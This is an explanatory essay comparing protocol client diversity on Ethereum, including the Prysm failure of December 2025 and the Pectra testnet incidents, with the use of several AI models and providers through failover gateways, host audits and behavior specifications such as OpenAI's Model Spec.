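# Why AI models differ from protocol implementations as sources of diversity

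## How diverse implementations of a protocol protect a network

A protocol is a set of rules that lets separate computers work together. It specifies which messages they exchange, in what format, and what each machine must do when a message arrives. Anyone may write a program that follows the rules. For some protocols, several teams each write their own code, and their programs run on the same network. The teams repeat much of each other's work, but a bug in one program usually doesn't stop the others.

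Developers can set up something that looks similar with AI, because many companies offer language models through near-identical interfaces. A product can keep two or three models available, switch when one goes down, or compare their answers. Whether a second model guards against the first one's mistakes, the way a second program does in a network, depends on what protects the network. Ethereum, the blockchain that carries the cryptocurrency ether, is a good case to study because its developers have long made a deliberate effort to promote diverse implementations, and they publish detailed accounts of when that diversity fell short.

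### One specification, many clients

The computers on Ethereum maintain a single shared ledger. Validators lock up ether as a deposit, or stake, which lets them propose new blocks of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. Ethereum divides time into fixed slots, with at most one block per slot and 32 slots per epoch. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have backed it, and users can then rely on it staying in the ledger. For this to work, machines that process the same block from the same ledger state must all compute the same new state or all reject the block as invalid.

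Each machine runs two pieces of software, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles blocks and votes. *SpecTrum* (Jeong, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested the five major consensus clients, each written in a different programming language: Lighthouse in Rust, Lodestar in TypeScript, Nimbus in Nim, Prysm in Go and Teku in Java. Execution clients include Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth.

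These programs all follow a conformance specification, a description precise enough to decide, for any input, whether an output is correct. A program written to satisfy a specification is an implementation, which Ethereum developers call a client. For most of Ethereum's history, developers of execution clients had only a paper in dense mathematical notation, written proposals for each change, and the behavior of existing clients to work from. They now have a specification written as a Python program. The Ethereum Foundation's *Specifications* justifies using Python on the grounds that prose is ambiguous and even mathematics leaves room for interpretation, whereas a Python function either returns the same value for the same input or does not. The clients must agree "byte for byte", and any deviation from the Python program counts as a bug.

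Developers also use the specification to produce tests. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Consensus Tests* workflow, a developer writes a scenario, a command turns it into a file (a test vector), and the client teams run that file against their own programs. The consensus side works similarly, with people writing the inputs by hand and a Python specification computing the right answers.

The protection a network gets depends on how its users are spread across clients, so ten clients would give little protection if nine had almost no users. *Client diversity*, a guide on ethereum.org, gives the thresholds for Ethereum. If a client with less than a third of the validators breaks, the others can still finalize blocks, but if it has more than a third, finality stops. If a client with more than two-thirds computes a wrong result, it can finalize an invalid chain, and the validators on that chain then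 face heavy penalties for returning to the valid one.

### The Prysm failure of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, the day after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all machines running Prysm ran out of computing resources. They had received votes that referred to a block from the previous epoch, probably sent by machines that were out of sync with the network. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt an old version of the ledger state by replaying past blocks, and some machines attempted this more than 700 times at once. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, the trouble lasted 42 epochs, during which 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, voting participation fell as low as 75%, and validators missed about 382 ether in rewards.

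The network kept running, and the failure stayed within one client, Prysm. The Ethereum developers' *Post Fusaka issues summary* estimates that participation dropped from about 97% to about 77%, roughly matching Prysm's share of the machines. Prysm's team announced a workaround at 4:34 UTC, less than two hours after the first problems, and participation was above 95% again by 7:12.

The Prysm incident was a success for client diversity, but a narrower one than it may seem, because Prysm stopped responding rather than giving wrong answers. The incident shows the value of availability diversity, which means having another provider that still answers when one is down. Behavioral diversity, which means having components that err on different inputs or in different ways, is harder to achieve and demonstrate.

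The network was also somewhat lucky in which client broke, because the same bug in Lighthouse would have stopped finality. Participation of 75% was only about eight points above the two-thirds that finality requires, and Prysm's developers noted afterwards that Lighthouse might hold more than 56% of the network. A 2026 count in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* puts Lighthouse at about 55% of consensus machines, although votes are weighted by stake.

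### Why the pattern works

A disagreement between two clients proves only that at least one of them is wrong. To work out which, Jeong and colleagues had to run the Python specification alongside the clients as a reference.

Ethereum's rules are also deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same block have exactly one correct result, so any mismatch between clients is evidence of a bug. This makes it easy to look for bugs with differential testing, in which a machine feeds the same inputs to every client and compares the results. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Jeong and colleagues generated 21,444 inputs this way and found 27 distinct disagreements among the five clients.

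Determinism also means that running more copies of a client doesn't protect a network against that client's bugs. *Improving Network Resilience Despite a Supermajority Client*, a forum proposal written when Geth made up 76% of the clients on the main network, points out that identical code gives identical results, so a thousand copies of Geth all have the same bugs. It proposes that Geth carry three versions of its critical parts and pick one at random for each block, which it estimates would make development two to three times slower.

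So the clients' code has to be separate, and it helps if their languages and libraries differ too. Four of the 27 disagreements arose because Lodestar stores 64-bit integers as JavaScript numbers, which cannot represent all of them. The largest possible value, for example, comes back as zero. Clients written in other languages did not have this defect. Teku, which uses a library that explicitly checks for numbers growing too large, matched the specification in all 27 cases.

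Finally, developers can find a bug and remove it. The *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists each client's problems around that upgrade, with a link to the report or code change for each. One entry under Prysm describes a cryptographic check that "disagrees with others". Prysm's team also traced the December failure to one code change and altered the logic in the next releases. However, Prysm had suffered a very similar failure in May 2023, also from rebuilding old states to check stale votes, and the fix made then did not prevent a related bug from appearing later.

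### Faults, failures and independence

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a component, from a failure, which is a wrong or missing output on a given input. A fault can remain in a program for a long time without causing a failure if the input that triggers it doesn't occur. The fault in Prysm, for example, had been on test networks for a month before the main network triggered it.

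Two components have failure independence when the chance that both fail on the same input equals the product of their separate failure rates. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs, or 100 in a million. The pair can therefore be much more reliable than either program alone, provided that something can tell which program is right when they differ.

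Now suppose that half of each program's failures come from a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the specification. That cause makes both programs fail on 0.5% of inputs. The joint failure rate, the share of inputs on which both fail, is then about 5,000 in a million, about fifty times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. A common-mode failure occurs when several components fail on the same input or event because of a shared cause. Two components can have different names, vendors and code and still always fail together. Such differences are called nominal diversity, whether or not they lead to different failures.

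### Human-written clients also fail together

Ethereum falls well short of the multiplication rule, and its test networks, where developers rehearse upgrades, have supplied two instructive examples.

In February 2025 an upgrade called Pectra went live on the test network Holesky. Seri-Levi recounts in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Geth, Nethermind and Besu all accepted an invalid block because each had the wrong value for one contract address. A large majority of the network ran one of those three clients and so voted for the bad block, and Holesky spent a long period without finality. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five execution teams had failed to configure the address correctly for that network, even though the teams were separate and had separate code.

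The next rehearsal, on the test network Sepolia in March, went wrong because of a fault in the specification. A rule in the upgrade required clients to treat every event record from the deposit contract alike and to raise an error on any record of an unexpected kind, but Sepolia's version of that contract emitted an extra kind. According to the *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (2025), all clients followed the rule, and any block that included a deposit became invalid, so machines began producing empty blocks. The official notice, *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025), reports that "many" execution clients were affected and adds that the problem could not occur on the main network. Because the clients were following the specification correctly, comparing them with one another would have shown perfect agreement. Diversity also complicated the repair, because machines with the fix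 would have split from machines without it. The teams therefore had to agree on a time and switch together.

In the May 2023 incident on the main network, Teku struggled with the same stale votes as Prysm. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, and the chain stopped finalizing twice, for four epochs and then for nine. Lighthouse stayed up because its developers had chosen to drop such votes, an example of behavioral diversity in which a different design decision happened to suit the circumstances. Prysm's team conceded that dropping the votes was the better choice in this incident, but argued that it would have caused trouble if the network had been badly divided.

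The disagreements that Jeong and colleagues found also suggest that clients tend to share mistakes where the specification leaves a condition unstated. The errors they attributed to clients total 54 over 27 cases, so on average two of the five clients were wrong in each. In two cases, a subtraction should have produced an error because its result was negative, but Prysm, Nimbus and Lodestar all continued with a bad number. The specification had never stated this condition explicitly. It relied on Python to halt with an error, and teams working in other languages had to notice that for themselves. The researchers found 22 of the 27 cases only because they had first written out such hidden conditions. These results don't give a failure rate for ordinary operation, since the inputs were deliberately extreme, and in 23 of the cases the clients agreed again once they applied every check that a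 voting machine applies.

Kamba and Sannai (2026), in *SPECA*, made use of this tendency for implementations to share faults. In an audit contest covering 11 Ethereum clients, they took each fault found in one client and searched for it in the others. Thirteen of their 17 valid findings came from that search. Nearly all were minor, and the proportion depends partly on where they looked, but the method would have been pointless if faults were independent. They also point out that differential testing reveals little when every team has misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, and they cite John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, which found correlated failures in independently written programs.

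Clients written by separate teams can also inherit the same bug from shared code. The same contest found a serious weakness in a cryptographic library outside the clients' own code, and Dapplion's *Lighthouse Update #43* reports five security advisories in early 2026 in networking libraries that Lighthouse depends on.

### From clients to language models

A language model gets its behaviour from training, whereas programmers write out the rules a client follows. An automatic process adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well, and further training steers it towards the kind of answer its developer wants. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete,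 so the same prompt can produce different answers. Most customers never hold the weights and instead send text to a vendor's servers through a programming interface. Many vendors accept requests in much the same form, so a customer may be able to replace one model with another by changing only an address and a name.

Models look like clients because they are just as easy to replace. But clients are only partly independent themselves, so the comparison is a matter of how much of the protection predicted by multiplying failure probabilities remains when the components are language models. For someone who has to rely on several models, the easiest part to check is what a second provider covers when the first is down. The next question is whether the behavior documents that some vendors publish can serve as the referee. Random sampling needs separate study because varied answers are easy to mistake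 for independent ones, and so does whatever models with different names have in common. Then come the questions of how to measure joint failure and what the measurements show for current models. Code that AI writes to a fixed specification is the case closest to Ethereum's. The remaining design questions are how to combine several models, what safety certifiers ask of deliberately different components, and under which conditions the protocol pattern carries over.

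## Failover between AI providers and what it protects against

Failover is the simplest use of a second AI provider. Software sends requests to one company's model and switches to another company's when the first stops responding. This gives an application availability diversity, the kind that kept Ethereum running when Prysm stalled. The benefit depends on how often both providers are down at the same time, and failover gives almost no protection against a model that responds promptly but incorrectly.

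### How a gateway routes a request

The program that does the switching is a gateway, which sits between an application and several providers. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, a catalog of gateway failures, name LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter as examples. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The application sends the request in one common format, usually OpenAI's, and the gateway translates it for the first provider on its list.
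2. The gateway checks whether that provider is working, using recent error counts and small test requests called health checks. If too many recent requests have failed, a circuit breaker (a rule that stops traffic to a failing provider for a while) sends the request straight to the fallback model.
3. Otherwise the gateway forwards the request and starts a timer. The attempt fails if the time runs out or the provider returns an error code, such as 502 for a server fault or 429 for too many requests.
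4. The gateway pauses and tries the same provider again.
5. After a few failures it sends the request to the fallback model and translates the answer back into the common format.

When many clients pause for the same time before retrying, a brief problem at the provider can cause permanent failures. Pandey and Singh ran 100 AI agents against a simulated provider that briefly returned errors. All the agents waited the same fixed time and retried at the same moment, exceeding the provider's rate limit on every round. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is to lengthen the pause after each failure and add a random amount to it, so that the retries spread out.

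The gateway also has to pass on the conversation so far, because the fallback model has no record of it. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026), 99.2% of the 750 failovers in which the gateway forwarded the history kept the context, compared with almost none when it didn't.

### How often providers are down

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI reported up to August 2024. The median incident took 1.23 hours to resolve for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures from the companies' status pages in early September 2026.

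| Service | Mean availability to August 2024 (Chu and colleagues) | Availability over 90 days to September 2026 (Notebookcheck) | Hours down per year at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 99.82% | 99.94% | 5 |
| Anthropic API | 99.92% | 99.5% | 44 |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 32 |
| Claude chatbot | 99.84% | 99.4% | 53 |

The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Chu and colleagues followed OpenAI's practice of counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, and each company decides what to report. OpenAI also warns that its figures combine all models, subscription tiers and error types, so a customer who depends on one model may have a different experience.

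User complaints have risen much faster than reported downtime. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes data from Downdetector, a site where people report problems, in which days of high disruption on AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* attributes 39 of the 51 to Claude. A day counts when reports exceed ten times the service's median, so the measure reflects sudden spikes more than total hours lost.

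Most of these outages probably have little to do with a model's reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause for language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A second provider with its own staff is a sensible defense against all four, provided that it doesn't share machines with the first.

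### What two providers can lose together

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, about what Anthropic reported for its API. That is 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or 13 minutes a year.

Both providers may also depend on the same component, such as a cloud region or a content delivery network (the servers that relay web traffic between a site and its users). If that component is down 0.05% of the time, it takes both providers down for 0.0005 × 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 hours, a year. It then accounts for 95% of the time when neither provider works, even though it is down only a tenth as often as either one.

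Outages can also coincide without a shared component. Chu and colleagues found that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. If every outage fell within those 40 hours of the week, the 13 minutes would become 55.

The same researchers report no correlation between outages at different providers and conclude that one can serve as the other's backup, but their counts are too small to establish either correlation or independence. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, against 11% of all days. Chance alone would give about three such days, or between four and five if outages happened only on weekdays. The two APIs, which matter more to a gateway, had outages on the same day less often than chance would predict. OpenAI's API had an outage on only 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, or 4%, against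 7% of all days.

#### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down within the same few hours. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Anthropic's main incident affected several Claude models and ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, according to Notebookcheck. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) puts the start of OpenAI's outage at about 14:43 and its first fix at about 15:17. Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

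If ChatGPT and the Claude chatbot failed independently at the 2026 rates in the table, both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year. Their incidents overlapped for at least 34 minutes that morning, which is three years' worth. This is weak evidence against independence, because people noticed the day for being unusual and OpenAI's error affected only some users.

Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", who are not named in Xinhua's account. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data center region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether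 the failures were a coincidence or were caused by a dependency outsiders could not see.

A gateway could still have helped that day. Google's Gemini had no official outage, although some users complained. Notebookcheck lists OpenAI's incident as covering ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so a product that fell back from Claude to OpenAI's API may have kept working.

#### Clouds and overflow traffic

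Providers that share a cloud can fail together, even if a shared cloud didn't cause that outage. Less than a week earlier, on 28 August, Anthropic had traced problems with two of its products to "an issue with an upstream cloud provider", according to Notebookcheck. Chu and colleagues, writing about 2024, note that Anthropic and Character.AI both relied on Google's cloud, so a customer using both may have depended on a single set of data centers. Such arrangements are nearly impossible to work out from outside, so a buyer who wants to count on a second provider has to ask both companies where they run their services.

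One provider's outage can also overload another. If two equal providers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, its customers' traffic would push the other to 120%. With three such providers, the remaining two would each run at 90%. Customers with low rate limits at the fallback provider are the most likely to suffer, because it rejects their sudden extra traffic.

Retries make overload worse. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 29 May 2026 in which services began recovering at 12:40 UTC, then failed again because retry traffic overloaded the system. Engineers moved the source of the retries to a separate cluster, and service returned at 17:05. This happened within one company's cloud, but customers of a failed AI provider could cause a similar surge at another provider if they all switched to it.

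#### The gateway itself

Every provider sits behind the gateway, so a fault there can cut off all of them. Pandey and Singh took three of their five examples from LiteLLM's public bug reports. In one, the gateway counted requests in progress to enforce a limit but didn't subtract those that ended in a provider error. After enough errors, the count reached the limit, and the gateway rejected every new request on the affected customer's key even though none were running. The bug therefore blocked requests when the application most needed failover. In another, a health check's slow database query held up all other traffic until it finished.

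Two more faults gave no sign of trouble. One gateway merged the arguments of separate tool calls into a single unreadable string. (A tool call is a model's structured request for the surrounding software to run a function, such as a search.) The other fault was in the researchers' own test gateway, which kept all conversation histories in a shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100, only about 28% of failovers kept the right context because the fallback model was receiving fragments of other conversations. Every response still carried code 200, which means success.

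#### Government orders

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 dates the order to 12 June. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

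Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, ten times the downtime in the example above, and retrying would not have helped. A customer who used one of the two models and kept the other as a fallback lost both. A fallback from another vendor would have protected the customer from this order, but not from an order that applied to every model above some level of capability or to every customer in some country.

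### Why routing does not catch wrong answers

A gateway switches providers when it receives an error code or a timer runs out, but a wrong answer usually arrives on time with a success code. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes standard terms for incidents in which a service's output departs from the intended behavior without producing an error response. Failover cannot respond to such an incident unless someone adds a check on the answers.

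Since each request goes to one model, there is also no second answer to compare with the first. The error rate of the whole arrangement is a weighted average:

error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

The overall error rate is the average of each model's error rate on the requests it receives, weighted by its share of requests. Suppose model A is wrong on 4% of requests and model B on 8%. If the gateway sends 70% of requests at random to A and 30% to B, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% = 5.2%, which is worse than using A alone. If B serves only as a fallback and handles 0.5% of requests, the rate is 4.02%.

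The average is still 5.2% whether A and B err on the same requests or on different ones, so independence doesn't change this result. The multiplication rule helps only when something compares or checks the outputs.

A router that considers the content of each request can do better than a random split, for example by sending programming questions to the model that is better at programming. This lowers the error rates in the formula, but it can't help with requests that every available model would get wrong.

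### What spreading users across models achieves

Dividing users among models limits how many of them a fault in one model can affect at once. According to Microsoft Azure, GPT-5.2 was degraded in seven regions of Microsoft's cloud for about 20 hours on 9 and 10 March 2026. A business that used GPT-5.2 in those regions for only a quarter of its customers could have confined the problem to that quarter, rather than having it affect all its customers.

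The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. Suppose each of four models has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, and the faults are independent. If everyone uses one model, there is a 10% chance that a fault affects everyone. If a quarter of users are on each model, the chance that faults affect all four groups during the year is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one group is affected is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The expected share of users affected is 10% either way, so spreading users across models makes failures more frequent but usually smaller.

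Dividing users among four models is often a good tradeoff, especially where a company can correct a few hundred bad decisions by hand but not a few hundred thousand. It offers weaker protection than Ethereum has, because healthy Ethereum clients can keep a wrong result from a minority of clients out of the ledger, while users of a faulty AI model keep getting its answers until somebody notices and moves them. Dividing users also doesn't help if all four models share the fault.

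### The cost of switching

A common request format hides many differences between models. Developers adjust their prompts to one model over weeks or months, and the same wording may work less well with another. This may be one reason older versions continued to attract traffic after newer ones came out, as Li, He and colleagues found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). They suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed an application's own tests. If a fallback model has never passed those tests, engineers don't know how well it will work in the application, and they start using it when they are already busy.

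The interface format also limits the choice of fallback. Li and colleagues tested 18 companies that host models and found that, on average, 12.2 of them offered each tested model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. Providers also accept different maximum lengths of text, so a fallback that is working normally still cannot take over a conversation that exceeds its limit.

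Tool calls are a particular problem for agents, because models differ in which tool they choose as well as in how they format the call. *AgentProv* (2026) records which tools a model calls in set situations and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation. So when an agent switches models halfway through a task, the second model may well approach the task differently from the first, perhaps repeating a payment or an edit if the history doesn't make clear what has already been done.

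Models also refuse different requests. A refusal is usually ordinary text with a success code, so if a security product's fallback model declines to analyze malware, the product can stop working while the gateway records a successful failover. Operators can give the fallback its own prompts and tests, and continuously send it a little real traffic to catch problems before an outage. This costs money, though a common interface was appealing partly because switching was supposed to be free.

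### The same open weights at several hosts

A customer can avoid most of these costs by using one model from several hosts. Some developers publish their models' weights, and any company with suitable hardware can then sell access to them. Li and colleagues observed 29 providers in late 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Several of these researchers work for AI Ping, which supplied their data, and they treat the results as a sample rather than a census.

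Failover between providers works well for availability. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others were slow on nearly 5%, so a gateway can benefit from switching between them. The gateway needs to check the response body as well as the status code, because some hosts returned code 200 with an error message or an empty body.

Failover between hosts of the same model does little to protect against wrong answers, just as running a thousand copies of Geth does little to protect against Geth's bugs. If the model's weights make a false answer likely at one host, they make it likely at the others. Random sampling may change what any one call returns, but hosts that run the model unaltered with the same settings all sample from the same probabilities.

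Hosts introduce differences of their own, mostly defects. A host may quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. It may also use the wrong sampling settings or a faulty chat template (the code that turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads). Comparing two hosts can expose such defects, but not errors in the weights they share.

#### Moonshot's vendor verifier

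Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check this. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the company's verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. Its measures include whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as the official one and whether the calls have the correct format.

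Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks in a later version: a test of whether the host enforces the right settings, two image tests, a mathematics test with very long answers, the tool-call test and a programming test. The long answers are meant to expose quantization damage and memory bugs that short ones can miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot found that misused sampling settings caused many of the odd results users had reported, but it also found widespread differences between other hosts and its own service.

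Some of these problems are not the host's fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM, a popular program for running models, and advises readers to use versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has a commercial interest in showing that rival hosts are worse. Still, Kimi customers have a published reference that anyone can run, and most model customers have much less.

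#### Statistical tests of what a host serves

Independent researchers had developed a more general test by 2024. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a host and from a trusted copy of the model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character, and then calculated:

distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the host's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

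If both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. The test flags a difference when the distance is larger than random variation would explain. In simulations, it caught a median of 77.4% of alterations such as quantization, using about ten answers per prompt. Audits of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 then found 11 that differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services were as far from the original as a different model would have been.

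A difference does not necessarily mean a loss of quality. On a programming test, the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Hosts may also add system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's text. *AgentProv* reports that these prompts can cause text-based tests to flag honest hosts for substituting a model, so it examines tool choices instead.

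A reseller that advertises a second model could be passing requests to the one the customer already has, leaving the customer without the diversity they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official models'. It also cautions that passing this statistical test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the samples collected.

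A host can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many queries an auditor then needs. If the host substitutes on a share ε of requests, and the auditor can recognize a substituted answer with probability q, each query detects the substitution with probability εq. The auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries to keep the chance of missing it below δ. For example, if the host substitutes on 10% of requests and the auditor has a 50% chance of recognizing each substituted answer, it takes about 60 queries to reduce the chance of missing the substitution to 5%.

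The hard part in practice is finding prompts that make q large without raising false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that remain unlikely for the claimed model under any reasonable settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a host substituted another model on 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

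## Whether AI models have a specification to be tested against

Comparing a host's outputs with those of a trusted copy of its model cannot show whether the model's answers are right. On Ethereum, a Python program defines the correct output. The AI industry has documents that set the format of requests and replies, and others that describe how a company wants its models to behave, but neither kind determines the correct answer to most of what people ask a language model.

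### The interface format

An interface format defines which fields a message contains and what each may hold, usually in a schema (a description that a program can check messages against). Open Responses' *Specification* sets out a shared format for many providers, based on one of OpenAI's interfaces. It is written in the style of an internet protocol, with MUST and SHOULD in capitals. For example, a connection that stays open must handle only one response at a time.

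A program can test such rules and return a pass or a fail. Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* offers 17 tests that anyone can run against a provider's server. One of them describes a function to the model and checks that the model returns a correctly formed function call. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, wanted a comprehensive test suite for the format and considers the existing tests part of one.

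Providers' formats still differ in detail. When a developer declares a tool, OpenAI's strict mode requires every property to be marked as required, while Gemini supports only part of the schema language, according to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026). A gateway therefore has to translate requests between formats, and a translated request can pass every format check and still lose information. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 685 translated requests from a set of artificial conversations. In 127 of them (18.5%), the translator produced a valid request but silently changed the prompt, a speaker's role or some tool information that the target format could have carried.

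These changes can alter a model's behavior. In one test, the application sent an instruction that disabled a command partway through a conversation, and one translator deleted the instruction. A Gemini model refused to use the command in all 11 trials with the instruction and in none of the 11 without it. So two models behind a gateway may disagree only because they received different conversations.

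The researchers' checker caught 95 of the 125 faults they planted, and they found 17 translations for which the vendors' documentation is missing or contradictory. Conformance testing of the interface is therefore incomplete, but vendors could fill most of the gaps by writing down the missing rules.

A well-formed output can still be the wrong one. In vLLM's published results, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls without a schema error, but this does not show whether the model should have made those calls. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave one open model either ordinary documentation or schemas for its tools. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones, and the model completed none of its tasks with either.

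Some developers now test the model separately from the schemas and code around it. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes software that lets a model operate a microscope. All 120 tests of the schemas and code pass every time, while 12 to 15 of the 15 tests with a live model pass, depending on the run.

### One request through three layers

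*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks whether it is safe to give their 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The model replies that melatonin is generally considered safe at that age and suggests trying it for a few weeks.

The interface is easy to check. The reply must be a message from the assistant, with a status of "completed" and some text inside. If two programmers wrote this test independently, their programs would give the same result.

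The next layer is the behavior document. OpenAI's document includes a rule about regulated advice, covering medicine, law and finance. Liao and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge, a model that grades another model's output. It found a violation when given only a simplified version of that rule, but none when given the whole set of rules, including that one. The graded reply and the rule were the same in both cases, so the test no longer has a definite result.

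Finally, no interface standard or behavior document specifies whether melatonin is safe for this child. That depends on the child's health, the dose and any other medicines, and a careful doctor would probably ask about them before answering. Two good doctors might also advise differently.

Only some clauses in the behavior document can be given a pass-or-fail test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells a bot to reply only with a single haiku, after which a user asks for three. The developer's instruction has priority, so one haiku passes and anything else fails. A clause about being warm, or about giving medical information without giving medical advice, has no such clear line between passing and failing.

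### What behavior documents are for

OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and last updated it on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The document ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can override its defaults, such as tone or length, but not its hard rules, most of which are prohibitions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", which makes it sound like a protocol specification. But OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read and debate, and usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text.

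Anthropic has moved further from the protocol model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses the text in training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Ethereum's specification is testable because implementations follow it mechanically, so Anthropic has deliberately given up some testability.

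That choice is reasonable because, as OpenAI points out, models often work in areas where people don't agree on one right answer. A rule precise enough to decide every case in advance would decide many of them badly. Better drafting can remove only some of the vagueness.

### How well models follow the documents

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their published specifications. OpenAI now publishes some figures on this, and outside researchers have run their own tests, mostly on older models.

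*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main measure, a deliberately modest one, was whether a company's models satisfy the company's own document when its own model is the judge. Anthropic's models did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

OpenAI's test suite has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its specification. Guo and Wolfe report compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest of the six models tested. Ethereum's developers would treat any comparable failure in a protocol implementation as a bug.

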